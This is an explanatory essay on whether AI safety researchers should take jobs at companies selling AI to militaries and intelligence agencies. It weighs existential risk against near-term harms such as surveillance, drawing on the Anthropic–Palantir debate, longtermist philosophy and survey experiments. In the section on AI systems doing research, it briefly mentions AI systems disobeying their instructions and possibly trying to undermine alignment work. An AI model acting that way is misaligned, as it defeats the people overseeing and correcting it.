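# Near-term harms, existential risk and the choice of AI work

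## What is the choice, and how did it come up in AI work?

Some people work on artificial intelligence because they think it could kill everyone. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Cal Newport attacked that estimate in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

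Safety work is research, evaluation, security or policy work meant to lower catastrophic risk from AI. In *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger gives the example of the Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic, where he works. One of the team's core duties is to find places where the company might be making a safety mistake.

The companies that pay for much of this work also sell AI to governments, including armies and intelligence agencies. Staff at these companies may therefore contribute to near-term harm, meaning serious harm that AI causes or helps cause now or within a few years, such as mass surveillance, political repression or unlawful killing. For example, an agency that already holds data on millions of people can use a language model to read, link and de-anonymise that data faster than any staff of analysts could. The essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, written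 after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War, argues for tracking this use of AI much as companies track cyberattacks and bioweapons.

So the choice is whether to take, keep or refuse a job that may lower existential risk and may also contribute to near-term harm.

### The exchange of November 2024

In early November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude, its family of language models, to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data-analytics company and defence contractor. Amazon Web Services would host the models. Claude would run in a Palantir environment that can hold data up to the "secret" level, one step below "top secret". On 11 November a blogger worried about the deal in *minority report* (2024). Futurism pointed out that Palantir had won a $480 million US Army contract that year for Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets.

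When someone asked Hubinger whether he supported the partnership, he replied on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that he thought it was good. He said that Anthropic had been very open about the deal internally and that the deal had not surprised him. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had run the text past the company, and said that the views were his own.

His main reason was that the US government is too important to shut out. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with it, and that "trying to just block the U.S. government out of using AI" would not work.

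Hubinger also feared an "everything-bagel AI safety", in which concentrating on catastrophic risk is never enough and a safety advocate must also prevent every possible government misuse of a model. The phrase adapts "everything-bagel liberalism", the columnist Ezra Klein's complaint about loading a public project with so many worthy aims that it achieves none of them well. Hubinger's argument for dividing labour is reasonable as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish which misuses a safety advocate can leave to others. He did say he would want people to think very carefully before crossing some lines, though intelligence analysis seemed to him "definitely fine".

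In a much angrier reply in evhub's thread, a commenter wrote that anyone involved in the project might end up with the blood of millions on their hands. The commenter feared that respected people doing this work would wear down San Francisco's moral inhibitions against it, until companies there shipped the best surveillance tools to dictators around the world. The commenter did not predict that Claude would pick out victims for the US government. As precedents, the commenter offered Facebook's part in the genocide in Myanmar, and Saudi executions over social media posts that the authorities had found with Western-built software, but gave no source for either. "Sure, xrisk may be more important than genocide," the commenter conceded, using the usual shorthand for existential risk. But the people involved would have to sleep at night knowing what they had done, and afterwards they might have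 no motivation left to work on existential risk.

The critic, not Hubinger, brought up genocide. Hubinger had compared catastrophic risk with typical government misuse, and had defended one use that he considered harmless or better. He wrote nothing that commits him to the view that existential risk would excuse helping with mass murder, and it would be unfair to argue with him as if he had. The critic's "may be" is a hedge, made for the sake of argument. Neither of them argued that one should take part even though the harm is real and grave, which is the position that makes the dilemma hard.

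Other people in the thread disputed the premise that shutting the government out could not work. One thought that a US government without Claude would build its own language models on the computers of the National Security Agency (NSA). A reply argued that this was arguably better, because the agency would not sell the result to countries like Saudi Arabia, and because most people in San Francisco already regard work for the NSA as morally grey at best, whereas Anthropic's involvement would signal to them that such work was fine. Tao Lin thought the partnership was probably good but doubted that delay was impossible. He wrote that bureaucracy stalls many military projects, and that exclusive deals with older contractors could plausibly set military AI back by two years or more.

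These commenters were arguing about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone takes a job or a company signs a contract and what would have happened otherwise. None of them had much evidence, but it matters who was right. If the agencies would have had an equally capable model within months, Anthropic's refusal would have protected few people directly, and the case for refusing would have to depend on something else, such as the effect on norms that the angry commenter described.

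### The limits on use, and who could check them

How much near-term harm the partnership could do depended on which uses Anthropic allowed. Another employee wrote in the thread that it had felt personally important to check this internally, and that the partnership was still subject to the terms Anthropic had published in June 2024. Those terms made exceptions to the company's general usage policy so that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic still banned disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Its support page also listed domestic surveillance as a banned use.

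This did not satisfy the sceptics. One objection was that American law already restricted spying on Americans, yet Edward Snowden's leaks had shown the agencies doing it anyway. American agencies had also run disinformation campaigns on Facebook, against its rules. If the agencies' use of Claude was classified and Anthropic's staff could not look at it, there was no good reason to expect the contract to stop an agency that badly wanted to break it.

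The critic also objected to the wording. Anthropic had introduced foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example", which left open the possibility of other exceptions. The critic suspected that only a tiny number of employees had seen the contracts, so a colleague who had "confirmed internally" might only have heard what other colleagues believed. The proposed remedies were modest. Anthropic would publish every exception and let a few employees review how the agencies used the models.

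None of this is evidence that an agency broke the terms. But an Anthropic employee who wanted no part in weapons or domestic spying could read the rules and still have no obvious way to find out whether the customer followed them. The dispute over military customers also spread beyond a forum. Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that by March 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in an open feud, which also threatened Palantir's business.

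### Three claims

The angry commenter's few lines touch on three claims that people tend to run together:

1. The priority claim: reducing existential risk matters more than preventing any near-term harm.
2. The permission claim: someone may therefore take part in a near-term harm in order to reduce existential risk.
3. The moral burden claim: the guilt, regret or loss of self-respect that people carry for what they did, or helped to do, undermines their later safety work.

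The priority claim ranks one goal above another, but it doesn't establish what anyone may do to reach the higher one. A doctor can believe that curing malaria matters more than any single patient's life and still have no right to infect a patient without consent. The "therefore" in the permission claim needs a moral argument to support it, and many people who accept the ranking reject the inference.

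The permission claim also depends on facts about the job. The work has to lower existential risk, and the harm has to be unavoidable. A commenter elsewhere in evhub's thread made this point about a different worry, Anthropic's part in speeding up the race to build more capable models. The commenter wrote that if the company's argument is that racing is bad but that it can't do alignment research otherwise, it should be "really really sure" that racing is necessary. The commenter put the chance that it is necessary below 50%. The same standard applies to a safety researcher who says that having a frontier model to study requires the Palantir contract.

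Hubinger defended the Palantir partnership without relying on the permission claim. If foreign intelligence analysis under these limits is acceptable in itself, there is no grave harm to excuse. The permission claim starts to matter when an employee comes to believe that the customer is doing something terrible. Stephen Fowler, another commenter, gave a hypothetical example in which a despot friendly to the US tortures to death tens of thousands of union activists and their families, using a list from the US that Claude had helped to compile from social media and mobile phone data. Fowler wanted to know what future event would make Hubinger call the partnership a mistake. It is a good question to answer before taking a job, because answering honestly gets harder once a salary depends on the answer. Fowler accused Hubinger of this kind of bias, calling his explanation "overly convenient",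 and later conceded that his own opening had been too confrontational.

The moral burden claim differs in being a prediction about people, and the commenter offered no evidence for it. Most objections to harmful work are appeals to care more about the victims. This one can persuade even someone who cares only about existential risk, because on this view the harmful work will weaken their motivation to reduce that risk. The remark about sleeping at night is a separate point, since having to live with a wrong might be a reason to avoid it even for someone whose later work wouldn't suffer.

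People who work in AI can also feel guilty about adding to existential risk. Ben Pace told Fowler that he found it odd to single out the Palantir deal, because he regarded adding another competitor to what he called a suicide race as an atrocity, and working with the US military as far less risky. In Pace's view, the worst thing an Anthropic employee contributes to is the building of frontier models, whoever the customer is. Some people act on that view. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His resignation set off the posts that Newport attacked.

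### The jobs

Five kinds of job come up repeatedly. They differ in how close the worker is to the harmful use and how plausibly the work lowers existential risk.

- A safety researcher at a company with military customers. Hubinger is the obvious example. The link to existential risk is direct if the research succeeds, while the link to a customer's conduct runs through the company's reputation and through any finding that makes the model more dependable for every user.
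- A product engineer at the same company, who makes the model faster or more accurate for everybody. An intelligence agency gets the improvement along with the schools and the law firms. The safety case for this job usually goes through revenue: the company needs money to stay at the frontier, and its safety researchers need a frontier model.
- A government sales engineer, who gets the model running on an agency's systems and helps its staff use it. This person stands nearest to the use, and may know more than almost any colleague about what the customer wants. The case that the job lowers existential risk is Hubinger's first argument, that somebody careful should be dealing with the government.
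- An outside evaluator at a group such as METR or Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. Evaluators sell nothing to an army. They do depend on the companies for access, and one participant in the thread wanted governments to run secure reading rooms so that an evaluator would need a government's permission to see a new model and not a company's.
- An academic whose laboratory runs on a company's grant. She can be several steps removed from any customer, and free to publish. The company still gains something from her name, and she has a reason to be polite about its contracts.

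A decent person might stay in any of these jobs, leave, or turn the offer down. One contributor to evhub's thread worried that Anthropic had hired too large a share of the safety field, but added that joining the company was not unethical. The contributor was concerned that a workplace influences what its people notice in ways that are hard to track or avoid, even when they are trying to stay virtuous and work on what matters for safety.

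## Does existential risk outweigh genocide or mass surveillance when someone picks a job?

The view that human extinction is far worse than any genocide holds up fairly well, even for people who care only about those now alive. It seems to favor a job that makes extinction less likely, whatever else the employer sells. But it is a much weaker basis for choosing a particular job, because that choice also depends on how much one person changes the risk. People who have thought about this for years still disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies raise or lower the risk of extinction.

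### Where the ranking comes from

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

In a world of about 8 billion people, the survivors would number 80 million, so killing them too would raise the death toll by only about 1%. Parfit's judgement must therefore rest on something other than the number of dead. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises much of this reasoning, lists some possible reasons in *High risk, low reward*: the loss of future lives, the projects left unfinished, and the end of every nation, culture, art and science. On this view, a genocide is in the same category as the war that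 leaves survivors, because humanity still has a future, even though a genocide can destroy a people for ever and nothing later makes up for it.

Nick Bostrom (2013) quantified the comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, then 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million of those lives in expectation (averaged over the possible outcomes). Bostrom advised anyone acting for the good of humanity to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he named "maxipok".

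The broader view behind this is longtermism, which makes the long-term future one of the key moral priorities of our time, according to the publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further in *The case for strong longtermism*, arguing that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, which they take to begin about a hundred years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions, including the choice of a career, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

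Their yardstick is the insecticide-treated bednet, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI they assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. How many lives that saves depends on how many lives are still to come:

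- On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.
- On a low estimate of 10¹⁸, it does as much good as saving a million.
- On a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, it does as much good as saving 100. Here humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

On the restricted estimate, only AI still beats bednets among Greaves and MacAskill's three examples. Asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives per $100, and pandemic preparation saves 0.02. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures, which are based on surveys of expert opinion and their own judgement. So for readers who won't bet on space settlement or conscious software, the case depends on the estimate with the least evidence.

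The arguments need different premises:

- **Parfit** needs the future to be long and, on balance, good if humanity survives. He also needs its loss to count as a great loss, whether for the sake of the people who would have lived or for the sake of what they would have carried on.
- **Bostrom** also needs future lives to count equally with present ones. He needs it to be right to multiply value by probability even when the probability is tiny, and he needs humanity to last for most of the billion years once it gets past the present danger.
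- **Greaves and MacAskill** need people today to be able to shift the odds predictably, in a way that doesn't fade. They think their conclusion survives many changes in how one values welfare, but they concede that the treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to it.

Greaves and MacAskill also attach conditions that matter a great deal for a job that does harm. They compare bednets with far-future benefits that people can get "without net near-future harm". They add another condition when they move from what is best to what people ought to do. According to Elliott Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of their paper, people should do what has by far the best effects if the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the act violates no serious moral constraint. Giving money to prevent pandemics easily meets that condition, but helping a government hunt down dissidents violates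 a serious constraint. Their argument therefore supports the priority claim but not the permission claim, which holds only if high enough stakes can override the constraint.

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, also suggests that the priority claim may hold for fewer decisions than its defenders suppose. Greaves herself has since taken up a similar worry. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more far-reaching form is true.

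### If only people now alive count

Many people think morality is about making people's lives go well and gives us no reason to create more people. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. If one of them is right, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ potential lives don't count in the calculation, because failing to create someone wrongs nobody.

Greaves and MacAskill reply, as Thornley reports it, that extinction is only one way the far future could go wrong. A misaligned superintelligence might fill it with miserable lives, and so might a dictator who used a superintelligence to stay in power forever. They think preventing that matters on every plausible moral view. This reply works against people who deny only that good lives need creating, but less well against a strict person-affecting view. Who gets born centuries from now depends on what happens before then, so the good future and the bad one would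 contain different people, and choosing the good one would make no particular person better off. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. Most person-affecting views still object to creating lives that are not worth living, so part of the reply holds.

Even for a reader who counts only people now alive, extinction in the near future would be the worse outcome, because it would kill 8 billion people, including every member of every group that a genocide could target. Its urgency depends on its probability. At Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, the expected death toll is over 800 million. At Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious 0.1%, it is at most 8 million, about the scale of the worst genocides of the twentieth century.

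The cost of saving a life through AI safety also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If only people alive today count, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that spending $1 billion would save 80,000 people in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is three times the cost of saving someone with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and everything else stays the same, the cost falls to $125. So someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can justify working on AI safety without counting future generations, but someone who thinks the danger is slight probably can't. Both figures may be too low now, because the estimate dates from 2021, when the only major foundation that focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it, and later money tends to do less good than early money.

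Delaying AI is also harder to justify if only people alive today count. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the population. If safe and powerful AI would prevent most of those deaths, which is very uncertain, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to be worth it for people alive today. For someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, a cut of less than 1 in 100 million would be enough. People who hold these two views can agree that extinction is worse than genocide and still disagree about whether AI companies should slow down.

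### Tiny chances of enormous value

Thornley describes a choice between spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and spending it in a way that would almost certainly help many people. The money would save 250,000 lives if spent on bednets, assuming their price stayed the same at that scale. Someone who always picks the option with the larger product of probability and value will choose the AI spending if preventing the catastrophe is valuable enough, even if the chance drops to one in a trillion. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most pressing objections to their view.

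One of their replies, for which Thornley refers to work by Beckstead and Thomas and by Wilkinson, is that refusing to be fanatical also has implausible consequences. The argument uses a chain of trades. Most people would give up saving ten lives for certain in exchange for a 99% chance of saving a thousand. Each later trade cuts the chance by another 1% of itself and multiplies the lives by a hundred again. After a thousand such trades the chance is about 1 in 23,000, though every trade looked like a good one. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was the mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can leave things no better. Both options are uncomfortable, but many people find fanaticism worse.

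Their other reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough for the problem to arise. This seems right about AI for society as a whole, since a 10% risk is far larger than the risks people insure their houses against. It is less clearly right for a single employee, because the chance that one researcher determines whether humanity survives is tiny.

But ignoring tiny chances is a bad rule for choosing a job. If a thousand researchers each cut existential risk by 1 in 100,000, together they cut it by one percentage point, yet under this rule none of them would have had a reason to do the work. By the same rule, ten thousand engineers who each contributed one small part to a massacre would all be excused.

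Fanaticism is more a reason to distrust the very large numbers than a reason to dismiss the risk. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a 0.01% credence that humans settle the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future lives, and how someone divides the remaining 99.99% then makes very little difference. An estimate that depends almost entirely on a scenario given a 0.01% chance is a strange basis for deciding whether to work on a surveillance contract.

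### Thorstad's argument from persistent risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants future people full weight and accepts multiplying value by probability. His own objection is to the assumption in Bostrom's calculation that people who survive the present danger will go on to enjoy most of a billion years. Someone who puts this century's risk at 20% needs a reason to think the next century will be safer.

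His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone. A cut from 20% to 18%, for example, has *f* = 0.1. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. The cut is worth the product of the two, which is *f* × *v* because *r* cancels. Eliminating this century's risk (*f* = 1) is therefore worth one century of human life. If 10 billion people live in a century, that is still an enormous good, but it is a million times smaller than 10¹⁶ lives.

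Thorstad tries several assumptions that might restore the higher value of reducing existential risk. If the value of each century grows in proportion to how far off it is, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. If it grows with the square of that distance, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. A 10% cut in the risk of every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths of one century. In each case, assuming a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable, which is the opposite of what most people worried about existential risk assume.

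Reducing existential risk becomes very valuable again if we assume that risk is high now and will soon fall very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, a 10% cut now is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth three. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

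He then argues that the usual reasons for expecting a safe period are weak:

- Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would cut the risk by the huge factor required.
- Rich societies may spend more on safety, as in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In that model, though, consumption causes the danger, whereas the people who are most worried blame new technology.
- Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid. They would do little against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

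That list omits the main reason for people who work on AI, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this idea aside in a footnote because he thinks it is too large for one paper. Greaves and MacAskill's AI example relies on a similar assumption, that whatever kind of superintelligence gains control could keep it for as long as civilisation lasts.

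Thorstad therefore hasn't refuted the view that this century's AI will settle the future for good, but he has shown how much someone who holds it needs to believe, including that the risk afterwards will be a small fraction of 1% per century and stay there. A safety researcher who expects AI to remain dangerous for the next thousand years should value this century's work far less than Bostrom did. Thorstad also allows that some work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and his models do little to weaken that justification.

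### What one job changes

The discussion so far compares the sizes of problems, but someone choosing a job needs to compare the effects of each job, and the two rankings can be very different.

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a safety job at an AI company cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. The company also sells its model to a government, which uses it in a repression that kills 100,000 people. The job's share of that repression is 1 in 10,000, or 10 lives. Nobody can measure the risk reduction or the share for a real job. But by Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $1 million of good safety spending cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million, so that figure isn't absurd for a year or two of a skilled researcher's work.

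| How the future counts | Expected lives the job saves | Ratio to the 10 lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now alive | 80 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 billion lives a century, with a 20% risk in every century | 500 | 50 to 1 |
| The same, but the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | about 80,000 | 8,000 to 1 |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | 100 million | 10 million to 1 |

The two middle rows apply Thorstad's models to the same job. Both give values far below Bostrom's figure, and someone who thinks future people matter but doesn't expect the future to be safe should probably use one of them.

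In the top row, extinction would kill 80,000 times as many living people as this repression, yet the job does only 8 times as much good as harm, because the worker's share in the repression is 10,000 times larger than their share in the risk of extinction. The shares will often differ this way, since the whole world affects whether humanity survives, while a few companies and one ministry may be enough to build a surveillance system.

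The 8 to 1 margin of benefit over harm disappears if the worker's share of the repression is 1 in 1,250 instead of 1 in 10,000. A government sales engineer could plausibly have a share that large, but a researcher who never meets a customer probably doesn't.

The comparison also assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. Suppose the same person could join an outside evaluator and do 90% as much for safety without contributing to the repression. Then taking the company job saves only 8 more lives in expectation but causes 10 deaths. Even if the priority claim is a reason to work on existential risk, it may not be a reason to do so for this employer.

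Mass surveillance is harder to put in the table because most of its harm isn't death. Suppose the government also watches 100 million people, and living in fear takes away 1% of the value of each life. That harm is equivalent to losing a million lives, and the worker's 1-in-10,000 share is 100 lives, more than the 80 the job saves. If the loss is a tenth of a percent, the share is 10 lives, and the job again does much more good than harm. There is no agreed way to weigh fear against death, so for people who count only the living, the decision can depend on how bad they think surveillance is.

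None of these adjustments matters in the bottom row. Even someone who carried out the entire repression alone would be responsible for 100,000 deaths, compared with 100 million expected lives. Many people will conclude that morality involves more than adding up outcomes, and that there must be some limit on what one may do, however good the cause. At the least, anyone who uses the 10 million to 1 ratio to justify a small contribution to repression could justify a very large one by the same reasoning.

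### When the job makes extinction more likely

The table is also based on the assumption that the job reduces the risk. If the same job also speeds up the development of dangerous AI, and that adds 2 in 100 million to the risk of extinction, the net effect is to raise the risk by 1 in 100 million. If we count only people alive today, the expected loss is 80 lives, plus the 10 from the repression. Including 10¹⁶ future lives made the job look very good when it reduced the risk, but now it raises the expected loss to 100 million lives, about a million times more.

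Speeding up superintelligence very slightly is enough to cancel the job's benefit. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that an extra year to prepare for superintelligence would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Then bringing superintelligence forward by 32 seconds would cancel a 1 in 100 million cut in that risk, and bringing it forward by about a minute would produce the harmful version of the job.

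Uncertainty about whether the job lowers or raises the risk also reduces its expected benefit. Suppose a person thinks there is a 55% chance that the job lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then a tenth of what it would be if the job were certain to lower the risk. Counting only people alive today, that is 8 lives, which is less than the harm from the repression. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives, it is still 10 million. In this calculation, someone who gives full weight to the far future can almost ignore the repression, but should put a lot of effort into finding out whether the job helps or hurts.

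### The dispute over safety jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers that do good, lists jobs at AI companies on its job board. Remmelt Ellen thinks that it shouldn't. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* he argues that even technical safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation. He gives four reasons:

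1. Safety researchers can't catch up. They try to find general methods for containing models while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.
2. Safety work helps to build more capable products. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make them more useful to customers, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for creating them.
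3. Competition changes the job. Managers can move people to work they never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues are bad for anyone's judgement about safety.
4. The company gets to look responsible. That helps it to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

The second reason is probably the strongest, since a model that does what its user wants is both safer and easier to sell. If the first is true, it has broad implications, because the same research would also be futile at a university. The fourth depends on how many engineers and politicians the appearance of safety wins over, which Ellen doesn't estimate. He reports a rumour, which he says he couldn't confirm, that Google managers had pushed DeepMind's safety staff to spend some of their hours on a product launch.

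80,000 Hours disagreed in the thread, replying that it thinks work at an AI company, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. It was more cautious in its review of these jobs, as Ellen quotes it. There it said that a leading but careful AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and that many roles at the companies mainly reduce risk. But it also guessed that slower progress in AI capabilities would be better, other things being equal. It asked readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and concluded that whether to take such a job depends on the person and the role.

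Ellen objected that people can click straight from the job board to an application without reading any of this. He had complained about some listings, and 80,000 Hours removed one because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting.

A commenter in the same thread argued that it is better for safety-minded people to join the companies, which may build superintelligence with or without them. In the commenter's view, a candidate who refuses leaves the job to someone less skilled and less worried. The commenter also thought that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive people who say "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" can shift what everyone believes. For these reasons, the commenter was willing to defend even jobs that advance capabilities.

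Ellen argues that treating this as an individual decision is limiting, because a whole community might start trying to restrain the companies if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the jobs and openly explained why. Both of them could be right. If one person refuses a job, the only change may be who fills it, but a company could struggle to recruit if a thousand people refused publicly. The effect of refusing therefore depends on how many others would follow. For most individuals that is very few, but an organisation that advises thousands of readers could influence many more.

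Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full account of his decision when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic in late 2025. He was joining to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how the model should behave. He thinks the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, Anthropic included, from trying.

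He joined Anthropic anyway. He believes, though with less confidence than he would like, that the company does more good than harm in expectation, because a company at the frontier can do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example of how to test for danger and supporting regulation credibly. But he doesn't treat the company's overall effect as decisive, because he cares most about whether his own presence there does good. He thinks that safety researchers can do good even at companies that do harm overall, and he names Hubinger among those at Anthropic whose work seems right to him.

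Carlsmith also gives the best objection to his own job, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replies that the instructions themselves can go wrong, that their content may affect how well training works, and that they matter for other risks, such as misuse by people who want power. These are reasonable grounds for trying the job, but they aren't evidence that it lowers the risk, and he doesn't claim they are. He took the job partly to learn more at first hand, and he says he would leave if he came to think it was a mistake.

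Neither side has measured what they disagree about. The limited evidence concerns the type of role more than the company. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, or protecting it from theft, probably speeds up development less than making it more accurate for every customer. The product engineer's job is the hardest to justify, because the revenue that pays for safety researchers also pays for the next, more powerful model.

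### When AI systems do the research

Carlsmith says the most promising plan he knows for surviving superintelligence is either to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem. The hope is that systems short of superintelligence can make rapid progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He calls this nowhere near good enough, because people would have little experience with those systems and would find it harder and harder to judge their work. Some of the systems might also be trying to undermine the effort.

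As AI systems do more of this research, counting the papers a person would write becomes a worse way to estimate their counterfactual impact. Suppose a researcher finds a result that other people would have taken two years to reach. If AI systems would have reached it in two months, the researcher has brought it forward by two months instead of two years. Those two months might still matter if they came just before a company trained something dangerous, but most research doesn't arrive at such a moment.

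Other work becomes more valuable. Someone has to decide which problems AI systems should work on, how much computing power goes to safety, and whether a plausible result is correct. If Carlsmith is correct that people will struggle to judge what these systems produce, one person who can catch subtle errors may have more effect than a whole team had before. Much of this work would also be easier inside a company that has the newest models, which strengthens the case for joining one.

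A system that can do alignment research can probably do much other AI research too, so making it more reliable may speed up both. This makes it harder to judge whether the work reduces existential risk overall. The safety benefit a person gives up by refusing an employer also depends on the work they would have done there. A researcher whose results AI systems could reproduce in a couple of months gives up little by turning down a company that sells to a repressive government, but someone who is among the few able to tell whether those results are sound might give up a lot.

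## Do near-term harms and existential risk compete, or does one feed the other?

For many near-term harms, it is roughly true that refusing any involvement means giving up some safety, as someone weighing a safety job against the employer's surveillance contracts usually assumes. But a few harms, mainly those that help a small group control everyone else, could also raise existential risk. When they do, that person has much less reason to accept the harm for the sake of safety.

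### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the sharp criticism the letter drew from other researchers who work on the harms of AI. They thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to harms the industry was already causing.

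The editors of *Nature* made the same charge that year, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords took a milder view. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but they called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said these fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material.

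The charge of distraction concerns money and careers as well as media attention. Bristow and colleagues list complaints that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students, have placed allies in influential jobs, and have diverted regulators, academics and funders from serious current harms. Those people dispute that they get more of the money. They also argue that fixing biased algorithms while nobody knows how to control powerful AI is itself a distraction, like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

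Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. Such talk would first have to cause something else, such as more hype and investment in AI, which would then have to take effort away from present harms. They doubt both steps. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the investment, and they suggest that the investment may have caused the worry about extinction instead of the other way round. They accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but executives can do this without mentioning extinction.

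### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

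People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Only the June survey asked for all three ratings. As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Reading about extinction did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In February it raised concern slightly, by 0.18 points on the same scale. The only sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June survey did not replicate it, and found a small difference in the opposite direction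 that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the June data.

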